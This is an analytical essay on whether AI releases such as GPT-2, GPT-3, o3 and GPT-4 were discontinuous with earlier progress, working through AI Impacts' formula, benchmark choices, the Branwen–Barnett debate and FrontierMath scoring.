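Researchers had mostly used Penn Treebank to test how well a method learns from less than a million words of newspaper text, whereas GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of other text. GPT-2's score counts in full if the metric is the ability to predict the test articles by any means, but it doesn't belong in the series if the metric is how much a method gets out of a fixed training set. AI Impacts' rule of taking the best thing known at each date favors the first reading. Comparing a web-trained model with a trend of models limited to the benchmark's own data makes its lead look larger, especially where that data is scarce. The results are consistent with this. Radford and colleagues reported large improvements over earlier models on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have about 1 to 2 million training words each, but a worse score than the previous best on One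 Billion Word.

GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage on WikiText, because Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from its training data. They did this because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues cite a test of how much such text can matter, using a rebuilt version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to its training data, without increasing the total amount, cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues say GPT-2's WikiText scores are probably worse than they would have been if it had been trained on Wikipedia. GPT-2 was also tested with its parameters fixed, while the previous records on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 came from models that adapted to the text during the test. Comparing GPT-2 only with models that didn't adapt raises its lead on Penn Treebank from 0.9 to 2.4 years, at the average rate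 of progress in points.

Text clean-up improved GPT-2's scores. These benchmarks split off punctuation and break up contractions, which makes their text unlike the ordinary web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Radford and colleagues reversed as much of this as they could while still being able to calculate the probability of the original text, and report that doing so lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The clean-up is defensible, because earlier models had learned these oddities from their training sets and GPT-2 had not. Without the clean-up's gain, GPT-2's Penn Treebank score would be 0.3 to 0.6 years early at the average rate in points. Its WikiText-103 record depends on the clean-up, since adding back even 2.5 points would raise its perplexity to 19.98, worse than Transformer-XL's.

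Penn Treebank's marker for unknown words was harder to remove. The benchmark's vocabulary has only 10,000 words, and the marker replaces all others, which make up nearly 5% of the text according to Gong and colleagues. A model trained on the benchmark learns where the marker is likely to appear. GPT-2 had few examples to learn this from, because the marker occurs only 26 times in its training data. How the marker is presented to a model can also change the score a good deal. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) reports splitting it into separate characters for its Penn Treebank tests, because perplexity is much higher when a model reads it as a special unknown token. The marker probably made GPT-2's lead look smaller than it was.

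GPT-2 also predicts text in pieces of words, while the earlier models predicted whole words. Each piece is easier to predict than a whole word, so a perplexity per piece would be misleadingly low. Radford and colleagues avoided this by dividing the total loss by the number of words, but word pieces may still have given GPT-2 an advantage. Ho and colleagues cite a recurrent network from before GPT-2 whose perplexity fell by 30% when researchers gave it word pieces and changed nothing else. A benefit that large would account for GPT-2's whole lead on Penn Treebank, where its perplexity of 35.76 is 23% below the old record. However, it is unclear how much of the benefit remains once the loss is divided by the number of words.

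Overlap between the test texts and the training data improved GPT-2's scores slightly, but on most benchmarks it helped the earlier record-holders at least as much. Radford and colleagues measured what share of the eight-word sequences in each test set also appeared in GPT-2's training data. On Penn Treebank it was 0.88%, compared with 2.67% that also appeared in the benchmark's own training set, from which the earlier models had learned. Across the benchmarks they checked, overlap averaged 3.2% with GPT-2's training data and 5.9% with the benchmarks' own training sets. On LAMBADA, removing every passage with any overlap raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

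Size made more difference than any of these details. The Penn Treebank models in Gong and colleagues' comparison had 24 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as GPT-2. Ho and colleagues estimate that 57% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 came from more parameters, 38% from more training data and only 5% from making better use of data, though they offer the split as an illustration. AI Impacts' rules count progress from a larger model in full. GPT-2 needed its size to set the Penn Treebank record. Radford and colleagues' version with 345 million parameters, as many as the largest version of Google's BERT model from 2018, had a perplexity of 47.33 and would have missed the record by less than a point.

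## How far ahead was GPT-3, and did the metric capture what surprised people?

On Penn Treebank, GPT-3 was between four months and two years ahead of the trend, depending on whether the earlier records fell by a steady number of points or by a steady percentage. In an online debate in 2021, Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, similarly estimated from a chart of the benchmark's records that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's score in one or two more years. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. The replies mostly objected to the choice of metric, not to his estimate.

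### GPT-3 on Penn Treebank

GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters. Brown and colleagues report a zero-shot perplexity of 20.50 on Penn Treebank, compared with 35.76 for GPT-2 fifteen months earlier. They could not use most of the other benchmarks GPT-2 was tested on, because GPT-3's training data contained the four that draw on Wikipedia, as well as a large part of One Billion Word. Penn Treebank was still usable because its text is older than the modern internet.

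The record series starts at 78.4 in September 2014 and reaches GPT-2 after 4.42 years. By AI Impacts' formula:

prior rate = (78.4 − 35.76) / 4.42 = 9.65 points a year

discontinuity = (35.76 − 20.50) / 9.65 − 1.25 = 0.3 years

With logarithms, the prior rate is 0.178 a year, equivalent to perplexity falling by about 16% a year:

discontinuity = (ln 35.76 − ln 20.50) / 0.178 − 1.25 = 1.9 years

These results are our own arithmetic from the published scores. The table shows how they change with the choice of earlier records.

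| Earlier records used | Discontinuity, points | Discontinuity, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to GPT-2 | 0.3 years | 1.9 years |
| September 2014 to September 2018, leaving GPT-2 out of the rate | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Only the step from the September 2018 record to GPT-2 | −0.7 (late) | −0.4 (late) |
| September 2014 to April 2019, adding a score per word piece | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-3's lead looks smaller when the prior rate of progress includes GPT-2, because GPT-2 was itself ahead of the trend and raises that rate. With GPT-2 excluded, GPT-3 came up to three years early. But someone who took GPT-2's five-month step as the new normal pace would have expected GPT-3's score sooner than it came.

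The last row adds a possible record that Brown and colleagues left out because they compared GPT-3 only with the best zero-shot result. *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019) reported a perplexity of 31.34 two months after GPT-2. Wang and colleagues took Google's BERT model, used an automatic search to decide where to add recurrent layers and which existing layers to freeze, and trained the result on the benchmark's own text. AI Impacts' rules would allow such training, but the score is a perplexity per word piece, so it doesn't belong in a series of perplexities per word. In the same paper, switching an older recurrent network from whole words to word pieces lowered its Penn Treebank perplexity by 17.8 points. The first row therefore remains the best estimate.

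### What the perplexity score left out

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had argued in 2020 that larger models would keep getting better, replied to Barnett that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reproduces the main part of the exchange.

Branwen accepted that perplexity had changed smoothly. He was willing to grant that OpenAI had gained two years on the trend, but asked why anyone should care.

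His next premise is that useful abilities had not improved smoothly. In his 2020 essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, he listed tasks that GPT-3 could do after seeing a few examples in its prompt, including arithmetic, translation and unscrambling anagrams. In the debate, he said that a model at 0.95 bits per character was a laughable toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless, and one at 0.80 was useful. Assuming five and a half characters per word, including spaces, GPT-2's Penn Treebank score converts to about 0.94 bits per character and GPT-3's to about 0.79, so the drop he described is roughly the one between those two models.

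The final premise is that nobody could say in advance which loss would bring which ability. In an imaginary conversation Branwen wrote, a forecaster can extend the perplexity line as far as anyone likes, but can't say at what loss a model could break into computers, how large a model must be before it learns from examples in its prompt, or how much money the next small improvement would earn. If all three premises are true, the two years Barnett found are measured on a scale that nobody can translate into a model's abilities or economic value.

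GPT-3's reception gives this some support. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the paper came out to "no fanfare and much scoffing", because a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed over the next six months as people saw what the model wrote, though the perplexity score had been public the whole time. This is the recollection of someone who took a side early, but it fits the idea that the surprise came from using the model.

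Branwen also objected to treating a continued trend as unremarkable. He sees progress as a series of S-shaped curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method. In his view, GPT-3 was important because it showed that the gains from making models larger had not levelled off yet. Some researchers had expected them to. Brown and colleagues cite a paper that noted that doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the LAMBADA record by 8 points without any examples in its prompt. Anyone who shared the paper's view would have been surprised by a model that was exactly on trend. Alexander thought Branwen's objection was a good point, but that it didn't refute the claim that progress is gradual and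 predictable.

### Can forecasters extrapolate abilities too?

Barnett replied that researchers track scores on particular tasks as well as perplexity, and study how the two are related. He would have been surprised to find many tasks where the score jumped suddenly as perplexity fell smoothly. One of his examples was a Google chatbot whose developers had people judge whether its replies made sense and were specific. Those ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* applies the same approach to GPT-3's benchmarks. It treats predicting which economically useful tasks a larger model could do as a further step, and Branwen doubted anyone could make that prediction.

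Barnett's approach can be applied to LAMBADA, where the record accuracy rose from 63.24% with GPT-2 in February 2019 to 68.0% with Microsoft's Turing-NLG a year later, or 4.76 points a year. GPT-3 scored 76.2% three months after that, which was 1.5 years early at that rate. With examples in the prompt it scored 86.4%, or 3.6 years early, though part of that lead comes from the prompt. A rate from a single year is weak evidence, but both results are of the same order as the perplexity figures. StoryCloze and HellaSwag test whether a model can pick the right ending for a story or a set of instructions. GPT-3's best scores there were 4 and 6 points below the records, so it added no years of progress on either test.

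The GPT-3 paper also contains evidence for Branwen's view. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the models' loss fell smoothly as computing power increased. Yet putting examples in the LAMBADA prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. A forecaster who had tested only small models would have concluded that examples reduce accuracy.

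Barnett accepted that there were exceptions, probably including arithmetic. Another participant explained how they could arise even if ability grows smoothly with size. Performance on a task often follows an S-curve, and developers increase the size of their models in large steps, so a single release can move performance from the bottom of the curve to halfway up. GPT-3 is also the first model with any score for some of these abilities, so there may be no earlier trend to compare it with.

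Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden change in AI, had taken up Branwen's argument. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to advance gradually, replied that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any current benchmark by extrapolating trends. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones, but he was sceptical of a jump that nobody could define. Barnett likewise found it a little suspicious that the things said to jump were the ones that are hard to measure.

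Yudkowsky answered that people want to know about milestones, such as when humans will land on the moon, and can't predict them from a smooth million-year trend in brain size. He conceded that a statement such as "GPT-3 became useful through prompting alone" is a poor basis for a bet, and that choosing the right milestone beforehand is much harder than recognising it later. He cited a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec as correct but unhelpful. Moravec predicted well when a $10 million supercomputer would match a plausible estimate of the brain's computing power, around 2010, but that date was almost no help in predicting when AI would match human intelligence.

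Alexander illustrates the problem with an invented AI whose perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. After 20 years, its perplexity is 80 and it is still useless. A year later, its perplexity is 79 and it can take over the world. By AI Impacts' formula, that last step is one year of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is zero.

People can still use a smooth trend to predict an abrupt milestone if they know where on the trend it lies. One participant gave the example of Go programs. Someone could have drawn a line through their ratings, marked the rating of human professionals, and forecast when the programs would start beating them. Nobody had made such a mark for GPT-3. Branwen asked Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how GPT-2 would behave at its size, or that a somewhat larger model would learn from prompts. Barnett could not, though he said this was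 a much more specific question than when a model would reach GPT-3's score.

Branwen's claim that nobody knew at what loss each ability would appear therefore holds up well. His claim that abilities jumped is less secure, because supporting it requires dated scores for those abilities, and Barnett was right that the debate had produced hardly any. Christiano's demand for a measurable quantity is reasonable when using the years-of-progress measure, but it doesn't show that unmeasured abilities improved gradually.

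### Does a jump count if money bought it?

Part of GPT-3's lead came from OpenAI's willingness to train a much larger model than anyone else had. In another online exchange, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether such a jump should count.

Shah considered GPT-3 almost a central example of continuous progress. OpenAI had a formula for how loss falls as models grow, tested whether it would continue to hold, and found that it did. Shah argued that if a developer gets better results by putting more resources into a predictable process, any break in the trend comes from the spending rather than the technology. Kokotajlo objected that several of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection also came from sudden increases in resources. Shah didn't deny this, but he wanted to keep the two causes separate because forecasters can study spending on its own and judge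 how likely it is to jump.

AI Impacts' formula does not make this distinction. It counts progress in full even when the progress came from higher spending, as it did for nuclear weapons. Another participant wanted to judge GPT-3 in a similar way, by how far it lowered the record and how long its training took, regardless of what OpenAI's researchers had believed about larger models. This rule is better for describing how early a score arrived. Shah's distinction is more useful for predicting the next jump, because someone who knows that the last one came from spending can ask how much more money is available.

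GPT-3's size was not far ahead of the trend. The largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 and 17 billion a year later, so the record was growing about elevenfold a year. GPT-3 followed three months later with 175 billion, a further tenfold increase that came 0.7 years ahead of that trend. A straight line through the same two records would make it 9.9 years early, but the counts were clearly curving upwards. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to cost, but the result agrees with Shah's view that GPT-3 was not a sudden break in investment. Kokotajlo also doubted that it was a discontinuity on any strategically important dimension.

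Kokotajlo was more worried about the future. He thought a prominent forecast of AI progress had mostly assumed, without argument, that nobody would suddenly spend vastly more, and he wondered whether a major power might be running a secret Manhattan Project. Shah estimated that an American project on that scale, five years old and about to finish, would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time, which cost about $100 million. At the rate OpenAI's *AI and Compute* gave for growth in the computing power used for AI training, that would be a discontinuity of slightly under four years. Shah thought AI Impacts' method might not report it as even a small discontinuity.

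### The ten-year threshold in a fast field

Shah took this as a reason to think that a large discontinuity in AI is unlikely. It is also a reason to doubt that ten years is a sensible threshold for AI, since a project 10,000 times more expensive than any other would fall well short of it.

If a factor of 10,000 equals slightly under four years, computing power was growing a little more than tenfold a year. A ten-year discontinuity would then require more than ten billion times the computing power of the previous record. At constant prices, a developer starting from $100 million would have to spend over a million trillion dollars, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual output. The trend itself could not have lasted ten years at constant prices either, because after six years of tenfold growth a single project would have cost about as much as the world's annual output.

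The problem is that the metric divides by the prior rate of progress. Before 1945, the effectiveness of explosives had been growing by about 0.1% a year, so an explosive twice as powerful as the previous record would have represented about 600 years of progress. At the rate before GPT-3, halving the perplexity record on Penn Treebank represents 3.9 years. A factor of two therefore easily counts as a large discontinuity in explosives but falls below the lowest threshold for a discontinuity in language modeling.

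GPT-3 had almost no chance of being ten years ahead on this benchmark. If progress is measured in perplexity points, even a perfect model, with a perplexity of 1, would have been only 2.4 years early. On a log scale, GPT-3 would have needed a perplexity of about 4.8 to be ten years early, less than a quarter of its actual perplexity. The absence of a ten-year discontinuity is therefore much better evidence of how fast the field was moving than of how large a step GPT-3 was.

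Lowering the threshold would help only to a limited extent. It was set high partly because old data contain errors of several years, which is hardly a concern for papers with known publication dates. But the trend is still uncertain. Estimates for GPT-3 range from 0.7 years late to 3.0 years early, so on this series a one-year threshold would mostly reflect how researchers choose the earlier records.

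### How much warning was lost

Calendar years are still a good unit for lost warning time, because passing a law or finishing a research programme takes years however fast AI is moving. Losing almost four years of warning to a trillion-dollar project would therefore be serious, even though it falls below AI Impacts' threshold.

Planners lost less notice with GPT-3. A planner who extended the logarithmic trend from GPT-2 in February 2019 would have expected a perplexity of 20.50 in the spring of 2022. GPT-3 reached it in May 2020, so the planner would have lost about 60% of the expected notice. On the straight-line trend, the expected date was September 2020, and the planner would have lost four months. It is useful to calculate the share of notice lost as well as the number of years, because the whole period of notice may be short in a fast field.

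However, all of this gives advance notice only of a score, and a planner could use it to prepare for an ability only if they knew which score would bring that ability. Some milestones also depend on things that perplexity doesn't measure. In 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT pushed them into doing so. By his account, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web interface would become.

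## What can be said when an ability has no earlier trend?

AI Impacts' formula needs at least two earlier records to give a number of years, and that number is too large to mean much if earlier scores barely changed. Both problems are common with new abilities, because researchers often start measuring an ability only when a model first shows it.

The prior rate is the slope between two earlier records. If there is only one earlier record, it has to serve as both, and the rate comes out as zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If there is none, the gain can't be measured either. If the two records are equal, the rate is zero, and the gain can't be divided by it. If the rate is tiny but positive, the formula works, but at a hundredth of a point a year, a gain of one point counts as 100 years of progress.

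In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right after seeing worked examples, while their second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right. They had no dated series of earlier scores to compare this with. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt is even harder to fit to a trend. One way to measure it is to subtract a model's score without examples from its score with them. On LAMBADA, that difference was negative for the smallest model and positive for GPT-3. A trend of steady percentage growth can't start from a negative number, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

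### FrontierMath and o3

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. No model had solved more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25%. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a retrospective by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, mathematicians at launch expected models to stay below 5% for years.

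Epoch AI published its first scores at the same time, so the series had only one dated record when OpenAI announced o3, which is too few under AI Impacts' rules. The table shows what the formula would have given if somebody had measured the best model a year earlier. We invented the 2023 scores and calculated the years ourselves, using a score of 25% for o3 and 0.1 years since the last record.

| Best score in November 2023 (invented) | o3's discontinuity, points | o3's discontinuity, logarithms |
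|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 years | no answer |
| 1% | 22.9 | 3.5 years |
| 1.44% | 41.3 | 7.7 |
| 1.9% | 229.9 | 49.1 |
| 2% | no answer | no answer |

An early version of the benchmark had 180 problems, so the difference between 1.44% and 2% is a single problem. One lucky answer from the older model could therefore change the result by two decades. If that model had solved two fewer problems than the 2024 record-holder instead of one fewer, o3's lead in points would have converted to about 21 years of prior progress instead of 41.

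Epoch AI's independent test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025 gave a score of about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had announced (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and o3-mini also finished ahead of o3. Because o3-mini had come out earlier in the year, o3 added no years of progress to the record in Epoch AI's series. Nine months after OpenAI's announcement, the best score in that series was GPT-5's 24.83%, still just short of the announced figure (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026).

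The gap has several possible causes. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version without Epoch AI's involvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have put more capable software around the model, used more computing power per answer, or run a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The computing power probably mattered, since Techstrong.ai's *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

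Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also had access to the solutions to all but 50 of the 300 problems it had commissioned and owned. Epoch AI was still preparing to hold those 50 back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The December score is weaker evidence than an outside test would have been, although none of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement.

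### Testing older models afterwards

Researchers can fill in a missing trend by running old models on the new test and dating each score by the model's release, as METR did with GPT-2 and GPT-3 for its time horizons. A later flight by an old aircraft can help in a similar way. AI Impacts found no transatlantic speed records for the fifteen years before Concorde's in 1973, so an unrecorded faster flight might have explained part of Concorde's lead. The fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner was in 1979, in an aircraft from 1965. Even if that aircraft had flown just as fast when it was new, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead.

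For GPT-3's arithmetic, the smaller of the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained can stand in for older ones. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* matches the fourth smallest to GPT-2 by size, and the smallest is about the size of the original GPT from 2018. The stand-ins probably score higher than the older models would, because Brown and colleagues trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens. Even so, accuracy on arithmetic did not improve from one small model to the next, and rose steeply only among the larger ones. Retesting supplies the two earlier points that the formula requires, but the rate of improvement between them is close to zero. The earlier trend on ARC-AGI-1 is slightly steeper, with the best score rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024).

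An old model may also fail a new test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. On FrontierMath, a model has to submit its answer as a Python function, and it can run code and use up to a million tokens. GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it would probably fail even a problem whose mathematics it could do.

The test may also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because a growing number were running out, but it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a trend joined scores from before and after these changes, some of the newer models' apparent gains would come from the changes to the test.

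### Borrowing a limit from a related trend

A researcher who can't measure the earlier rate may still be able to show that it was no faster than some other rate. AI Impacts did this for the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of 1858. AI Impacts had no long data series for the world's largest ships, but had one for the Royal Navy's largest warships going back to the seventeenth century.

The largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest ship in the Royal Navy, so the world series lies on or above the naval one at every date. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the two were close together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* notes that the RMS *Persia*, then the largest ship in the world, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. A series that started at or above another and ended at about the same level can't have risen faster on average. With W for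 the world record, N for the naval record, and t₀ and t₁ for the start and end of the period:

(W(t₁) − W(t₀)) / (t₁ − t₀) ≤ (N(t₁) − N(t₀)) / (t₁ − t₀), if W(t₀) ≥ N(t₀) and W(t₁) = N(t₁)

The argument also works with logarithms. At the navy's rate of growth, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead by weight. If the world's ships had grown more slowly than the navy's, the *Great Eastern*'s lead was even larger.

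FrontierMath has a lower limit of this kind because no score can be below zero. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the benchmark's launch 20 months later, the best score can't have risen by more than 2 points, or 1.2 points a year. At that rate, the 25% score in December 2024 came at least 19 years early. Starting the trend from GPT-3 in May 2020 raises the minimum to about 52 years. If we instead count the 10% score in April 2025 as the first advance, it came at least six years early on the trend from GPT-4. We again calculated these figures ourselves.

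However, the limit applies only if the trend was a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, zero is infinitely far down, so an earlier score of zero puts no limit on how fast scores had been rising. The best models might have gone from 0.02% to 0.2% to 2% in two years, a tenfold increase each year. In that case a score of 25% would have been only about one year early. A test with 180 problems can't distinguish 0.02% from zero, so the early scores can't show whether the trend was linear or exponential. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives some reason to take the exponential curve seriously, since it predicts roughly exponential growth when scores first rise above the level of guessing. The naval argument also depends on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts found that the warships fitted a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size about 11 years after the *Great Eastern*, so no ship of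 that year could have been more than about 11 years ahead by tonnage.

### Scoring the answers more finely

On FrontierMath, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. This kind of scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right, and its chance of success on each step is p, independent of the others. Its chance of solving the problem is then p²⁰. The table shows results for an invented series of models whose success rate on single steps rises by 15 percentage points a year.

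| Year | Success on one step | Success on 5-step problems | Success on 20-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 65% | 11.6% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% |

The last model is exactly on trend on single steps. On 20-step problems, the same model is 59 years ahead of trend in percentage points but about three months behind on a logarithmic scale.

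This question was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps resulted from the researchers' choice of score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scores, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens of an arithmetic answer were wrong, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Larger test sets also showed that some small models that had appeared to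 score zero were occasionally right.

The reply explains many sudden jumps, but the finer score isn't right for every purpose. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a number with four of its five digits right. Some jumps may also have causes other than the scoring. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* attributes the abrupt improvement in arithmetic mainly to the narrowness of the task, which a model can do consistently once it starts to learn the method.

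Later work has shown that it is hard to predict a practical score from a smooth one. The most natural fine-grained score is the probability that a model gives to the right answer. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this isn't enough to predict accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, only some runs learned the ability. The chance of success changed gradually with size, but scores could still jump in a series with one model of each size. Outsiders normally see a series like this because frontier developers release only a few very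 expensive models.

This probability is harder to measure for a reasoning model, because it depends on the steps the model writes before its answer. Researchers can instead run the model many times on each problem and count the successes, which would distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand attempts from one that is never right. This takes a lot of compute on problems that need hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and it still counts only final answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that models may reach such answers through memorisation or shortcuts rather than sound reasoning. Checking each step of a proof would give a finer score and a better measure of the ability, but older models would need the same checks before there was a trend.

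### Giving no verdict

The remaining option is to leave the record unmeasured, as AI Impacts does. Its data on Atlantic crossings show why this can be sensible. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was much faster than his first and was 1,465 years ahead of the trend. The first crossing may simply have been slow, and by the second the crew had gained experience and Columbus knew where he was going, so AI Impacts doesn't attribute the jump to better ships. For much of the time between then and 1841, AI Impacts had speeds only for slave ships, and it didn't look for jumps there because other ships may have been faster.

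It is most honest to leave a record unmeasured when the possible estimates range from one year to 230, as they do for o3. But new abilities are the most likely to lack a trend, and they are also the ones that worry people who expect AI to change suddenly. A count of discontinuities that omits them could be low even if new abilities regularly arrived all at once. A researcher can still report the gain in ordinary units, with its dates and any minimum that a related trend supports. For o3, that would be a rise from 2% to a claimed 25% in about six weeks. This was at least 19 years early if progress had been linear, but there is no useful minimum if it had been exponential.

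### Progress behind a threshold

Sometimes the earlier trend exists on a different metric, as with the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not take the transatlantic speed record from ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919, a converted bomber became the first to do so, averaging 106 knots, about four times the liners' record speed.

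For such a jump to happen, the hidden technology must be improving faster than the record holder and be well ahead of it by the time the hidden technology crosses the threshold. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because range and speed are physically linked. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its engines must first get it moving fast enough to cover the distance. Grace puts the minimum speed for the shortest Atlantic crossing at about 7,000 knots, ignoring friction and the curvature of the Earth. In the late 1950s, that speed alone was enough for a discontinuity of hundreds of years. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this, though not from the record for crossing the Atlantic.

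Something similar may have happened with language models and long problems. If a model gets steadily better at single steps but still makes errors in long arguments, its score on FrontierMath stays near zero until it can avoid them. This hypothesis fits the abrupt rise in scores after models began to reason at length, but it needs support from dated scores on shorter problems. A hidden trend would help explain the jump but wouldn't make it any smaller. Steady progress in aircraft design helps explain the 1919 flight, but the time needed to cross the Atlantic still fell abruptly.

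### Revenue has to start somewhere

Revenue from language models has a threshold too, since it is zero until somebody sells access to one. Suppose a company earns nothing for years, then $10 million, $30 million and $90 million in successive years. The formula can never measure a discontinuity for the first year of sales, because the earlier rate was zero. Revenue tripled between the first and second years of sales, so the third year's $90 million is exactly on trend.

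In the 2021 debate about GPT-3, one participant argued that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so this step doesn't distinguish AI from products that develop gradually. He expected GPT-3's revenue to grow fairly smoothly once it had started. His opponent largely agreed about the curve but thought the starting points were the informative part. He gave the example of the total economic value of horses, which probably changed smoothly over long stretches that began with events such as domestication and the invention of the stirrup. Someone who studied only the smooth stretches would learn little about what had caused them.

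A broader metric can avoid a starting value of zero. Total spending on translation, for example, was large long before language models could translate, so the first sales of an AI translator would hardly change it. Total spending is a fair test of whether AI has changed the translation business, but it could hide a sudden change in what AI can do. Revenue from AI translation alone has a different weakness, because it starts only when a company decides to sell. A laboratory could have a useful model for a year before offering it to customers, and the revenue figures would date the ability a year too late.

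## Was GPT-4 ahead of trend on the metrics that reach back before it?

GPT-4 was roughly 1 to 1.5 years ahead of trend on METR's time horizons and about four months ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. We calculated both figures from published scores using AI Impacts' formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be a more natural choice, since it combines many benchmarks, but it has too few reliable scores from before GPT-4.

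### Why the index can't judge GPT-4

The index is based on a statistical model from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each language model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the published ones as closely as possible. If a model has only a few published scores, many capability values fit them about equally well. The paper therefore excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and the public index also leaves out every model released before 2023.

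Epoch AI relaxed these rules for a study of past progress and calculated provisional scores for some older models. DeepMind's Gopher got 104.0 (December 2021), GPT-3.5 got 118.6 (March 2022) and GPT-4 got 125.8 (March 2023). The uncertainty intervals for GPT-3.5 (104 to 122) and GPT-4 (115 to 133) overlap. The 14.6-point rise in the 14 weeks between Gopher and GPT-3.5 is too short and too uncertain to extrapolate over the following year. Doing so would put GPT-4, which scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5, ten months behind trend. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and it left out 2019 and 2020 because it had only two data points for those years.

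### Time horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-4

METR's series goes back to GPT-2. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran the models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people, and read its time horizon off that curve. METR (2026) repeated the measurement for 14 models with a larger set of tasks.

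| Model | Announced | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds (0.04 minutes) | not measured |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds (0.15 minutes) | not measured |
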